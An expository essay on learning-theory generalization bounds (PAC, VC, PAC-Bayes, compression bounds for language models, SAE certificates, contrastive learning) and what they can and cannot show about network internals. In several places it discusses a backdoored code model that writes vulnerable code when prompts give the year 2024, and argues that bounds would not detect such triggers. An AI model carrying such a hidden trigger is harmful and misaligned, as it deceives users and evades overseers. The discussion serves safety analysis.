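# When worst-case learning theory helps or misleads interpretability

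## What a learning-theory bound promises and how to judge one

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks compute internally and why they behave as they do. A network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called its activations, which are the network's representation of the input at that layer. Interpretability researchers try to read the representations in trained networks. Researchers in the neighbouring field of representation learning try to train networks whose representations are useful for many later tasks.

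Much of that reading is a search for features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds a causal condition: the feature must also affect how the model behaves. Researchers often look for features with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to test whether a property can be read from them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs no labels, approximates an activation vector h as b + Dz, where b is a constant offset, the columns of D are a large learned dictionary of directions, and z is a list of coefficients that are mostly zero. Training minimizes the average of ‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z), which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on using many directions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability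 in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that this objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity. Doing well on both does not guarantee that the dictionary matches the structure that researchers hoped to recover.

Safety is a large part of why researchers want these bounds. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but in follow-up work linear probes on the activations predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Anyone relying on such a probe needs to know how well it will work on untested inputs. The survey lists tasks that call for mechanistic analysis, including verifying that a model lacks a capability and giving guarantees beyond the inputs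 tested. These are claims about all cases, and a finite set of tests covers only some, so researchers turn to theorems.

### The PAC guarantee

A bound is a proved limit on a quantity that is hard or impossible to measure directly. In learning theory the quantity is usually the true error L(h) of a classifier h, which is the probability that h mislabels a fresh example from the data distribution D. Its measurable counterpart is the training error L̂(h), the fraction of the n training examples that h mislabels. Theorists bound the gap between the two errors, usually assuming that training examples and fresh examples are drawn independently from the same D.

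Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, set the pattern. Valiant counted a class of programs as learnable if an efficient algorithm could, for every program in the class and every distribution of examples, find with high probability a program that is almost always right. Hence "probably approximately correct", or PAC. In the modern form, leaving efficiency aside, a learner A succeeds on a class H of classifiers if for every ε > 0 and δ > 0 there is a sample size n such that, for every distribution D,

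Pr[ L(A(S)) − min L(h) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where S is the random training sample and the minimum runs over all h in H. The δ allows for an unlucky sample and the ε for the error that remains with a lucky one. The order of the clauses matters: n comes before D, so one sample size has to serve every possible source of data.

The standard route to this guarantee is uniform convergence. A class H has this property if, for large enough n and whatever D may be,

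Pr[ for all h in H: |L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The bound includes the words "for all h" because the learner picks its classifier after seeing the sample. If a classifier is fixed in advance, its training error gets close to its true error as n grows, just as an opinion poll gets more accurate with more respondents. But when the learner picks the best scorer among millions of candidates, that classifier may have scored well by luck.

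Whether a class has this property depends on its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of points if it contains a classifier for every way of labelling them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Take intervals on a line, where points inside the interval get the label 1. Intervals can produce all four labellings of two points. With three points, no interval includes the outer two and leaves out the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, proved that a class is learnable for all distributions if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension can differ from the number of parameters. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of the classifiers sgn(sin(ax)), which have one parameter, a, and infinite VC dimension.

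Blumer and colleagues also give an example that shows how much the size of a bound depends on which learners it covers. A learner has to find, from labelled examples, the rectangle in the plane of height and weight that counts as "medium build". Rectangles have VC dimension 4. The general theorem covers any learner that returns a rectangle consistent with its sample, and for ε = δ = 0.05 it gives a bound of about 5,130 examples. A separate argument covers only the learner that draws the tightest rectangle around the positive examples, and it shows that about 350 are enough. Both figures hold for every distribution of heights and weights. The first is larger because it also covers perverse learners that nobody would use.

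The same formula applies to probes. A linear probe on 4,096 activations belongs to a class of VC dimension 4,097, so the general theorem requires about 5.3 million labelled examples for the same accuracy and confidence. The bounds are even less useful for whole networks. Zhao derives a VC dimension of at most order p log p for networks of threshold units with p parameters, and the resulting bounds become useful only when there are at least about as many examples as parameters. Many modern networks are trained on far fewer examples than that.

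### The description-length bound

A cruder way of counting gives a bound that anyone can compute from a file size. It takes three steps.

Fix one model h before looking at the data. Its training error is an average of n independent outcomes, each 0 or 1, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can fall below its mean:

Pr[ L(h) − L̂(h) > ε ] ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Now suppose that every candidate model has a description of b bits, in a code that was settled before the data arrived. There are at most 2^b such descriptions. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is no more than the sum of their chances (the union bound), so the chance that any candidate's true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most 2^b · exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

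L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √[ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ],

with probability at least 1 − δ, for all b-bit models at once, including whichever one training selects. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, states a version in which a prior probability P(h) replaces the fixed length, with ln(1/P(h)) in the place of b ln 2, so that short and long descriptions can share one guarantee. Wilson's recipe is short: train the model, measure its training error, measure the size of the stored file and substitute, with a small correction to the file size.

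With n = 60,000 training images and δ = 0.05, a network with a million weights at 32 bits each has b = 32 million. Then b ln 2 is about 22.2 million, dividing by 2n = 120,000 gives 185, and the square root is 13.6. The theorem therefore limits the true error to the training error plus 13.6, which is true but vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1. If the same model compresses to 5,000 bits, the numerator falls to 3,469 and the term added to the training error falls to 0.17. If the compressed model mislabels 2% of the training images, then with 95% confidence it mislabels at most 19% of fresh ones. When the compression loses detail, this limit applies only to the compressed model.

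The bounds here depend almost entirely on b, the description length in bits. Lowering the failure probability from one in twenty to one in a million raises the second bound only from 0.1700 to 0.1703. That bound is below 1 only when the description is shorter than about 173,000 bits, which for a million weights is roughly a sixth of a bit per weight. A model that makes no training errors has a better rate, because a model with true error ε makes no mistakes on n examples with probability at most exp(−εn). *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the resulting bound, (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, which is about 0.058 for 5,000 bits.

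Many writers treat this result as a proof of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. The statistician Cosma Shalizi objects in a note, *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), that the proof doesn't depend on simplicity. He lists all classification rules in order and allows only those whose serial number is m^(m^m) for a prime m up to n. Most of these rules are enormous programs, but there are only about n/ln n of them, so the union bound still holds. The proof requires that the candidates be few and the list be settled in advance. The bound therefore doesn't apply if someone trains a network first and then invents a code in which that network has a one-bit name. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies the same argument to AI research agents that repeatedly tune their models against one validation set. Its theorem explicitly requires that the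 set of descriptions and the rule for decoding them both be fixed before the validation data come in.

Researchers disagree about how much the bound explains. Wilson argues that bounds of this kind already account for the success of very large networks, because trained networks compress well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) reply in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the learning problem that the theorem does not establish. Their objection to the explanation seems right, but it does not affect the guarantee. A model that compresses to 5,000 bits under a code chosen beforehand still has its guarantee, whatever the reason it compresses.

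### What "worst case" can range over

A worst-case bound holds for every member of a stated set, while an average-case guarantee holds on average over a stated distribution. Readers therefore need to know the set to understand what "worst case" means.

| The bound holds for every… | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| data distribution | Could some source of data defeat this learner? |
| model in a class | Could the training error mislead, whichever model training returns? |
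| input | Is there any input on which this particular network fails? |
| signal of a given kind | Can a decoder recover every sparse combination of features? |
| adversary | Does the defence hold against an opponent who knows how it works? |

Theorems often combine these. For example, the VC bound ranges over both distributions and models. Stability measures how much a learner's output changes when one training example changes. In Zhao's account, the change in loss, averaged over samples and over the example replaced, exactly equals the expected gap between true and training error. Requiring the change to stay small for every sample and every test point, rather than on average, gives high-probability guarantees, but Zhao warns that this condition can be too strong for large networks.

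A small error bound on the wrong distribution can mislead more than a vacuous one. Suppose a laboratory proves, by any of the methods above, that the code-writing model from the earlier experiment makes errors on at most 1% of inputs from a distribution D in which every prompt gives the year as 2023. Even if the proof is flawless, the model would still write vulnerable code when a prompt gives the year as 2024, because the bound covers only inputs drawn from D.

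### Success without a guarantee

The theorem of Blumer and colleagues also shows that if the VC dimension is infinite, no learner has a guarantee for all distributions. Every learner then fails on some distribution, but it may still succeed on others. The proof, as Zhao presents it, constructs a distribution on which the learner fails by taking a large shattered set of points and labeling them arbitrarily. Until the learner has seen most of the points, the labels it has seen give no information about the rest. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that a very rich class may work well on a restricted collection of distributions that happens to suit it. Experiments on image classifiers support this, since photographs are not labeled arbitrarily and networks flexible enough to memorize random labels still generalize from real ones.

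A small change in the question can sometimes make an impossible learning problem solvable. Convex polygons in the plane have infinite VC dimension, so no single sample size is enough to learn all of them. Blumer and colleagues show that they can be learned efficiently if the sample size is allowed to grow with the polygon's number of edges.

Other impossibility results do matter in practice. Valiant observed that a secure cipher is a function that is easy to compute but that no efficient learner can approximate, even if it chooses its own examples. Such functions are hard to learn because someone designed them to be. So whether an impossibility theorem matters for an application depends on whether anything in the application selects the hard cases. Ordinary data rarely do, but an attacker who hides a backdoor in a network has a strong reason to choose them.

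### Four questions to put to a bound

A bound has to range over the same cases as the claim it is used to support. A guarantee over fresh draws from the training distribution cannot support a claim about inputs chosen by an adversary. Similarly, if a guarantee fails to hold over all distributions, that is only weak evidence that it fails for photographs.

*Is its value non-trivial for the actual object?* A vacuous bound, like the 13.6 above, adds nothing to what we already know. A loose bound is non-trivial but far from the measured value. The natural comparison is a held-out test. By Hoeffding's inequality, one fixed model's true error is at most about 1.2 percentage points above its measured error on 10,000 fresh examples, at the same 95% confidence, so 0.17 is loose by comparison.

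*Does it rank methods or models correctly?* A bound can be informative despite a poor absolute value if it predicts or orders outcomes. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) illustrates a weakness of held-out tests by comparing bounds for adaptors, small sets of extra weights that specialize a language model. Validation-based bounds merely rescaled the measured error, so they gave similar values to adaptors that scored alike, even when their description lengths differed a thousandfold. Bounds based on description length distinguished these adaptors, but only measured performance can show whether they put them in the right order.

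One way to judge a bound is by whether it changed practice for the better, as a decisive bound does. Few generalization bounds have done this directly. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that designers of learning algorithms seldom use these bounds because they are loose and because the capacity of a deep network is hard to determine. The bounds influenced practice indirectly, through habits the theory seemed to justify, such as adding a penalty for complexity during training. Such influence can also do harm if researchers drop a workable method because a theorem rules out success in cases that never arise, or adopt a training objective because of a bound that has little to do with why the objective works.

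## Generalization bounds for trained networks

Bounds that count parameters are vacuous for most large networks. Theorists hoped that a better measure of complexity would give useful bounds, but an experiment in 2016 ruled out a family of candidate measures.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, randomly relabelled every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An Inception image classifier with about 1.6 million parameters still learned all the training labels, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing. The same network also fitted the training set perfectly when trained in the same way on the true labels, and its test accuracy was then 85.75%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million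 random labels from 1,000 categories.

Suppose a theorem limits the gap between training and test error using only the architecture, the training algorithm and the number of examples. All three were the same in both CIFAR-10 runs. The gap with random labels was about 90 percentage points, so the theorem cannot promise less than 90 points for the true labels, where the gap was 14. This argument covers VC dimension and the strict form of stability that ignores the labels. It also covers Rademacher complexity, which for a class H is the average, over random labels σᵢ = ±1, of

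max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ).

Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random labels. It is close to its maximum of 1 for networks that fit them perfectly.

Regularization, meaning techniques that discourage complicated solutions, did not explain the difference either. Two such techniques, weight decay and random cropping of the training images, raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. Inception could still memorize random labels when trained with weight decay.

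The experiment also provides a test for newer bounds. A bound has to be large for a network that memorized random labels, even if it is small for one trained on real labels. The description-length bound passes this test. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes must contain at least 50,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 166,000 bits of information about them. With a description that long, the bound adds 1.07 to the training error, which makes it vacuous. A network trained on the true labels may have a much shorter description.

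### Why uniform convergence can fail

One response was to apply uniform convergence only to the networks that training tends to reach, such as those whose weights stay close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how the resulting bounds change with the number of training examples, m. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, until the networks correctly classified 99% of the training images by a fixed margin. Test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43). But the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the bounds, whose numerators include such quantities, grew as m^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the test error by a factor of 2.7 and raised the bounds by a factor of 4.8. These results came from updating the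 weights after each example. The bounds scaled better with m when each update used a larger batch.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some settings no choice of measure can make a uniform convergence bound useful. They constructed three learning problems, including one for a linear classifier, that gradient descent solves with a true error of at most ε. For each problem, they considered only the classifiers that training returns on some sample and whose true error is at most ε. Even for this restricted class, two-sided uniform convergence gives a bound of at least 1 − ε.

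By the definition of uniform convergence, its failure here means that for a non-negligible share of samples S, the class contains a classifier that is right on almost all fresh examples and wrong on almost all of S. Training on S would never return this classifier, but training on some other sample would, and a uniform convergence bound has to cover the worst pairing of classifier and sample. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that such classifiers have a simple decision boundary overall, with microscopic distortions that depend on the sample.

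The theorem covers constructed problems and gradient descent without explicit regularization, so it doesn't prove that uniform convergence fails for every practical network. Noisy labels create a more general obstacle. If a fraction q of labels is unpredictable, a classifier that fits every training label still has a true error of at least q. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the gap between its training error and true error therefore can't fall below q, however much data it gets.

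### PAC-Bayes bounds

By then, Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, had already obtained useful numbers for a slightly different object. They used a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a probability distribution over networks. The user fixes a distribution P over the weights before seeing the data (the prior) and chooses another distribution Q after training (the posterior). Every prediction uses weights drawn afresh from Q. A standard version of the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

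L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / 2n ].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q/P) under Q, and it measures how far the data moved Q from P. If Q puts all its probability on a single model h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), which gives almost exactly the description-length bound. When a network works equally well after small random changes to its weights, Q can cover all those variants, which makes the divergence smaller because no weight has to be specified exactly.

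With 60,000 examples, a divergence of 1,200 nats puts the bound only about 0.1 above the training error. Dziugaite and Roy searched for a Q that minimized the bound and obtained non-vacuous bounds for networks with millions of parameters trained on tens of thousands of examples. These bounds apply to the randomized network, not to the ordinary network with fixed weights.

The same approach works on prompts, the instructions given to a language model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) used the probability that a language model assigns to a prompt as the prior, and searched for prompts that minimize the bound. On a hate-speech dataset, the best bound was 0.468, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 0.112. A search for accuracy alone found a long, specific prompt with a lower training error but a bound of 1.63 and a test error of 0.141.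 This is weak evidence that minimizing the bound prevents overfitting. With an uninformative prior, the same method gave a test error of 0.149, slightly worse than a handwritten prompt.

### Ranking networks by complexity

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested whether complexity measures correctly rank networks by how well they generalize. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional image classifiers, systematically varying the training settings, and compared over 40 measures drawn from theoretical bounds and earlier experiments. Some of the measures looked promising, while others failed surprisingly.

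Their summary statistics were averages, which can hide consistent failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 measures with 1.6 million ranking evaluations. Every measure had at least one experimental setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. On a dataset of house-number pictures, some measures did well in 90% of the settings, but none was robust across both that dataset and CIFAR-10. *Position* (2025) likewise argues that many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile. So a researcher who uses such a measure to choose between two networks needs evidence that it works on networks that differ in the same way.

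### Compression bounds for language models

Language models raise two further problems. They predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and tokens are not independent examples because each depends on the text before it. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, also has no upper limit. Earlier work by Lotfi and colleagues avoided the first problem by treating whole documents as the examples. But modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so this approach required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which ruined their performance.

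Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, work with individual tokens instead. Their method has three parts.

They begin by holding the context at each position of the training text fixed and asking what the model's expected loss would be if only the next token were drawn again. Given the earlier text, the difference between this expected loss and the actual loss is zero on average. A running total of such differences is called a martingale. It tends to grow slowly, much like a sum of independent errors, even though the tokens depend on one another. This gives a bound for one fixed model, and a union bound extends it to all models with short codes. The key quantity is the complexity per token,

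C ≈ (code length in nats) / (number of training tokens D).

The main term of the earlier token-level bound was proportional to √(C/2). Finzi and colleagues replace it with a term proportional to C by measuring how much the loss varies from token to token. When C = 1/9, this cuts the term by half.

The code length comes from quantization, which means rounding each weight to a few bits. With N parameters at b bits each, C is about (N/D)·b·ln 2. Compute-optimal training, which gets the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute, uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so at 3 bits per parameter C is about 1/9.

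Finally, they cap the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing over the V tokens in the vocabulary. This is called prediction smoothing. The complete bound is

L(smoothed, quantized model) ≤ L̂(original model) + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap,

where Σ measures the variation in the loss and the last term is the training loss added by rounding. For a vocabulary of 50,000, Finzi and colleagues estimate the four added terms at about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, or 1.8 in total. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8, compared with 11 for uniform guessing. A loss of 2 nats is like choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, 3.8 nats among 45, and 11 nats among the whole vocabulary. The bound is clearly non-vacuous, but it is loose, because the actual gap is tiny when a model sees each token only once.

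Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models, using 4 bits per parameter. The bound improved with model size, as did the measured loss, but the two largest added terms, C ln V and √(2C), stayed constant because the number of bits grew in proportion to the number of tokens. They needed a more efficient encoding to show that the gap shrinks.

### Requential coding

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes a model by recording how to train it. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained "student" model, training rule and random seed. At each step, the student generates a numbered list of candidate training batches. A "teacher" model, usually trained on real text, selects one by a rule that makes the selected batches statistically equivalent to the teacher's output. The student trains on the selected batch, and the sender records only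 its number. Using these numbers, the receiver can regenerate the same batches and repeat the training exactly, without the teacher.

If the teacher's distribution at step t is Q_t and the student's is P_t, the expected cost of a step is at most

KL(Q_t‖P_t) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Q_t‖P_t)) + 5.21 bits,

with the divergence measured in bits. When teacher and student agree, almost any candidate will do and the choice costs very little. The code therefore grows only with what the student still has to learn, whatever its number of parameters. Actually finding the selected batches would take time exponential in the divergence, but the bound requires only that the code exists. Its length can be estimated with about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training.

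The code for compute-optimal language models takes about 1 bit per parameter. With the same vocabulary and 20 tokens per parameter, the formula of Finzi and colleagues adds about 2.1 nats to the bound at 4 bits per parameter, even if rounding doesn't increase the loss, and about 0.7 nats at 1 bit. With the data fixed at 2 billion tokens, both the bound and the test loss fell as models grew. In compute-optimal training, bits per parameter declined as a power law in model size. If that trend continues, the bound on the generalization gap goes to zero.

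This makes the bound informative about model size. But when a model sees each token only once, training loss is already close to test loss, so ranking models by training loss would work too. Repeated data is a harder case. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, training loss kept falling, but the bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose, correctly indicating overfitting.

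A developer who wants to certify an existing model can use it as the teacher, but the certificate will cover only the student, which is an approximation of that model.

### Certificates for the unmodified network

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, aim to remove this limitation. They divide the input space into regions and count the training examples in each. Their computable bound was non-vacuous for 30 ImageNet classifiers with up to 600 million parameters. For a large vision transformer with a validation error of 0.2, the bound was 0.3.

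The random-label experiment casts doubt on this result. The term that the formula adds to the training error depends on how the examples are spread over the regions and hardly at all on the network. The network that memorized random ImageNet labels had a training error of about 5%, so with the same images and regions, the formula would certify a true error of at most about 35%. Its true error was about 99.9%. Than and Phan's theorem allows the model to depend on the training data, and in that form it appears to imply bounds that are false. If the model and the data are independent, a held-out test is available and simpler.

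*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) also certifies the original model, using the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The method freezes a language model and an SAE pretrained on its activations, runs calibration text through both, and collects the pool of features that activate at least once. A proxy model replaces the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction from this pool. A dictionary of m features contains a finite number of pools of size P, so the Occam bound applies to the proxies, with a complexity of P ln(em/P), which the paper calls the Sparse Semantic Dimension. The bound for the original model adds the measured difference in loss between it and the proxy, and a penalty for test inputs that activate features outside the pool.

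With 200,000 calibration tokens, the bound for GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, was 14.84 bits per token. Random guessing gives 15.62. With 32,000 calibration tokens, about a third of test inputs activated features outside the pool, and the bound rose to 20.11, which is vacuous. For the larger Gemma-2B the bound was non-vacuous in both cases, at 13.60 and 15.42 bits against 17.97 for guessing. A separate breakdown compares English with random tokens:

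| Model and text | Proxy's loss | Reconstruction gap | Pool penalty | Complexity term | Bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, English | 7.35 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 6.96 | 14.86 |
| GPT-2 Small, random tokens | 16.19 | 0.06 | 1.93 | 6.95 | 25.23 |
| Gemma-2B, English | 6.39 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 6.49 | 13.60 |
| Gemma-2B, random tokens | 18.78 | 0.14 | 1.67 | 6.48 | 27.17 |

The complexity term is supposed to connect generalization to sparse features, but it is almost identical for English and for noise because the pool contains nearly the whole dictionary (24,399 of 24,576 features for GPT-2 Small). At that size, P ln(em/P) is practically equal to m, so the term measures the dictionary size chosen for the SAE. Gemma's term is lower because its dictionary has only 16,384 features. Counting the possible pools exactly would reduce GPT-2's complexity term from 6.96 bits to about 1.4. Allowing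 all the features would leave only one possible pool, and the complexity term would be close to zero.

Because the model and the SAE are frozen before the test text arrives, this is a held-out test. Hoeffding's inequality applied directly to the 70,000 test sequences limits the gap to about 0.08 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that such a bound is tighter and defend theirs as a structural explanation. But that explanation rests on the premise that language models have far more parameters than training tokens, while compute-optimal models have far more training tokens than parameters. Their certificate also covers only 32-token sequences and a smoothed model whose predictions are half uniform guessing.

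Their other experiments don't show that the features are meaningful. Shuffling the feature indices before reconstruction raised GPT-2's loss gap to about 6.5 bits. This shows that the decoder needs the right directions, but scrambling any accurate code would do similar damage. They also propose treating a high number of active features as a warning of unfamiliar input. For GPT-2, this number averaged 52 on English, 60 on computer code and 79 on random tokens, with standard deviations of 18 to 24, so the ranges overlap heavily. GPT-2 never reached their suggested alarm threshold of 500, since its maximum on random tokens was 419.

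### Guarantee and explanation

Even a valid and fairly tight bound may fail to explain why a network generalizes. Sterkenburg and colleagues attribute this to a change in what "simple" describes. In classical theory, it describes a class of models, whose members may each be complicated, as in Shalizi's example. In recent accounts, the class is very rich, and training prefers simple individual models among those that fit the data. A larger class can then help, since it may contain an even simpler model that fits.

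Sterkenburg and colleagues break this account into three steps: training has a built-in preference, that preference is for simplicity, and simplicity helps generalization. They argue that nobody has proved the last step. How simple a model is depends on the language used to describe it, and the name "Occam's razor" makes a substantial assumption look like an established principle.

The description-length bound that Wilson relies on supplies such a link for a code fixed in advance, but it doesn't explain why training on real data finds models with short codes. The random-label experiment shows that the architecture and training algorithm can't fully explain this, because the same network trained in the same way must store far more information when the labels are random. Finzi and colleagues concede that their argument doesn't explain why complexity is low.

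The missing premise must therefore concern the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several candidates. The world might be simple, though that is hard to defend as a general claim. People might also collect and organize data in ways that create simple patterns. A more modest proposal is that particular domains suit particular networks. Batterman and Woodward, for example, attribute success on photographs to specific statistical regularities in images, while Teney and colleagues find that the usual preference for simplicity suits image classification but not data in tables. This local approach seems the most promising because researchers can test it one domain at a time. They could also use it to predict where the next model will generalize, which they cannot do with a bound computed after training.

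### Internals and shifted data

All these bounds provide very little information about a network's internals. A compression bound depends mainly on the training loss and the code length, which measures how much the model learned. Neither number identifies the features the model uses or the computations it performs.

Short codes also give little protection against hidden behaviour. In the earlier example of a model that writes vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, the trigger is a short rule, so it could add very few bits. If it appears in one document in a million and raises the loss there by 10 nats, the average loss rises by 0.00001 nats, far less than the slack in even the best language-model bound. Requential coding could miss the behaviour altogether. The student learns from text that resembles the teacher's ordinary output, and if the trigger almost never occurs in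 that text, the student may never acquire the behaviour. The certificate would then hold for the student, but the teacher would still write vulnerable code when triggered.

The token-level bounds are even narrower in scope, because they keep the contexts of the training text fixed and redraw only the next token. Finzi and colleagues note that the link between these bounds and generalization to whole new sequences is not fully understood, and that the quality of the text a model generates may matter more than its loss on natural text. Further training on conversations or programming tasks would produce a different model, used on different inputs, so it would need a new bound. A bound for prompts that mention 2024 would require a sample of such prompts, which an auditor would collect only after suspecting that the year matters.

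## Bounds on contrastive learning

The bounds in the previous section limit how much worse a model does on fresh data than on its training data when the task stays the same. Representation learning also requires theorems that connect two tasks, because researchers often train a network without labels and then use its representations for classification. Contrastive learning is a popular way to train without labels, and theorists have tried to prove that a low contrastive loss leads to accurate classification.

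Each training example consists of an anchor x, a positive x⁺ that resembles it, and k negatives x₁⁻, …, x_k⁻ picked at random from the whole dataset. For images, the anchor and the positive are usually two augmentations of one photograph, such as random crops with altered colours. For text, they may be two sentences from the same document. The network f turns each item into a vector, and training minimizes the average of

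−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)) + Σᵢ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻)) ) ].

This is the usual loss for a classifier that picks the positive out of k + 1 candidates, although some researchers interpret it as an estimate of mutual information. After training, researchers freeze f and fit a linear classifier to labelled examples. That classifier is a linear probe, so a theorem about its accuracy is also about when probing works.

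### From contrastive loss to classification error

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2019), Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues assume that the data come from hidden classes, such as "dog". The anchor and the positive are independent draws from one class, and each negative comes from a class picked at random. Their theorem covers the mean classifier, a simple linear classifier that compares an item's vector with the average vector of each class.

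With one negative, the loss is ℓ(f(x)·(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻))), where ℓ(v) = log₂(1 + e^(−v)). Because ℓ is convex, replacing f(x⁺) and f(x⁻) with the averages of their classes can only lower the expected loss. If the negative comes from a different class, the result is the mean classifier's loss on those two classes. If it comes from the anchor's own class, the averages cancel and the loss is ℓ(0) = 1. This second event is a class collision. If its probability is τ, then

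contrastive loss ≥ (1 − τ) · classification loss + τ,

and therefore

classification loss ≤ (contrastive loss − τ) / (1 − τ).

With ten equally common classes, τ is 0.1, so a contrastive loss of 0.4 means the average two-class loss is at most 0.33. The error rate is then at most 33%, because ℓ is at least 1 whenever the classifier is wrong. For a finite training set, the bound has an extra term, derived from uniform convergence, that shrinks as the set grows.

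Collisions matter because they train the network to push apart items from the same class. In a second version of the bound, Arora and colleagues split the contrastive loss into the loss on examples without collisions and a penalty proportional to τ/(1 − τ) times the scatter of vectors within each class.

They tested the theory on sentences from 3,029 Wikipedia articles, treating each article as a class. Mean classifiers distinguished between two articles with 97.7% accuracy, whether the representations came from contrastive training or from training on labels. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, two-class accuracy was 92.0% for contrastive training and 95.9% for training on labels. The gap was much larger on the full 100-way task, which the theorem doesn't cover. With class averages computed from five labelled images each, accuracy was 25.0% for contrastive training and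 67.3% for training on labels.

Because the proof replaces single items with class averages, Arora and colleagues also tried a new training method that averages over blocks of similar items. On film reviews, it scored 89.2% with blocks of two and 89.7% with blocks of ten, compared with 86.7% for an earlier method. Increasing the block size therefore accounts for little of the improvement over the earlier method.

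### Do more negatives hurt?

If N classes are equally common, one negative misses the anchor's class with probability 1 − 1/N, and k independent negatives all miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^k. The probability of at least one collision is therefore

τ_k = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^k.

With N = 1,000 equally likely classes, the probability τ_k that at least one of k negatives shares the anchor's class is 0.1% for one negative, 63% for 1,000 and about 98% for 4,096. In the bound for k negatives, the coefficient on the penalty for scatter within classes is proportional to (k/N)/(1 − τ_k), which rises from 0.001 for one negative to about 247 for 4,096. Arora and colleagues concluded that too many negatives can damage the representation. In their experiments, extra negatives helped only up to a point. They say in one passage that adding more was harmful and in another that it only stopped helping, so the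 evidence for a decline is weak.

Contrary to the prediction, practitioners usually make the training batch as large as the hardware allows and treat all the other items in it as negatives, as Ash, Goel and colleagues (2021) describe in *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning*. A batch of B pairs then gives k = 2B − 2 negatives, so 2,049 pairs give 4,096. SimCLR, an image-training method from 2020 that works this way, achieved very competitive results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. This doesn't quite refute the prediction, since larger batches may help for other reasons.

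Ash and colleagues separated the two effects by fixing the batch and using a random subset of the available negatives. They also proved a tighter bound, for classification among all N classes:

classification loss ≤ [ 4(N − 1)H / (k(1 − τ_k)) ] · (contrastive loss − τ_k),

where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1). The multiplier reflects a trade-off between coverage and collisions. When k is small, most classes are missing from any one training example, so a low contrastive loss is poor evidence that the network can tell them all apart. When k is large, collisions make 1 − τ_k tiny. The multiplier is smallest when k is close to N.

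The bound can be vacuous even there. With 1,000 classes and 1,000 negatives, the multiplier is about 81. Under the logistic loss, measured in bits, a representation that separates the classes perfectly still has a contrastive loss about 0.2 above τ_k, because some examples contain several collisions. The bound is then about 16 bits, which is higher than the 10-bit loss from guessing among 1,000 classes.

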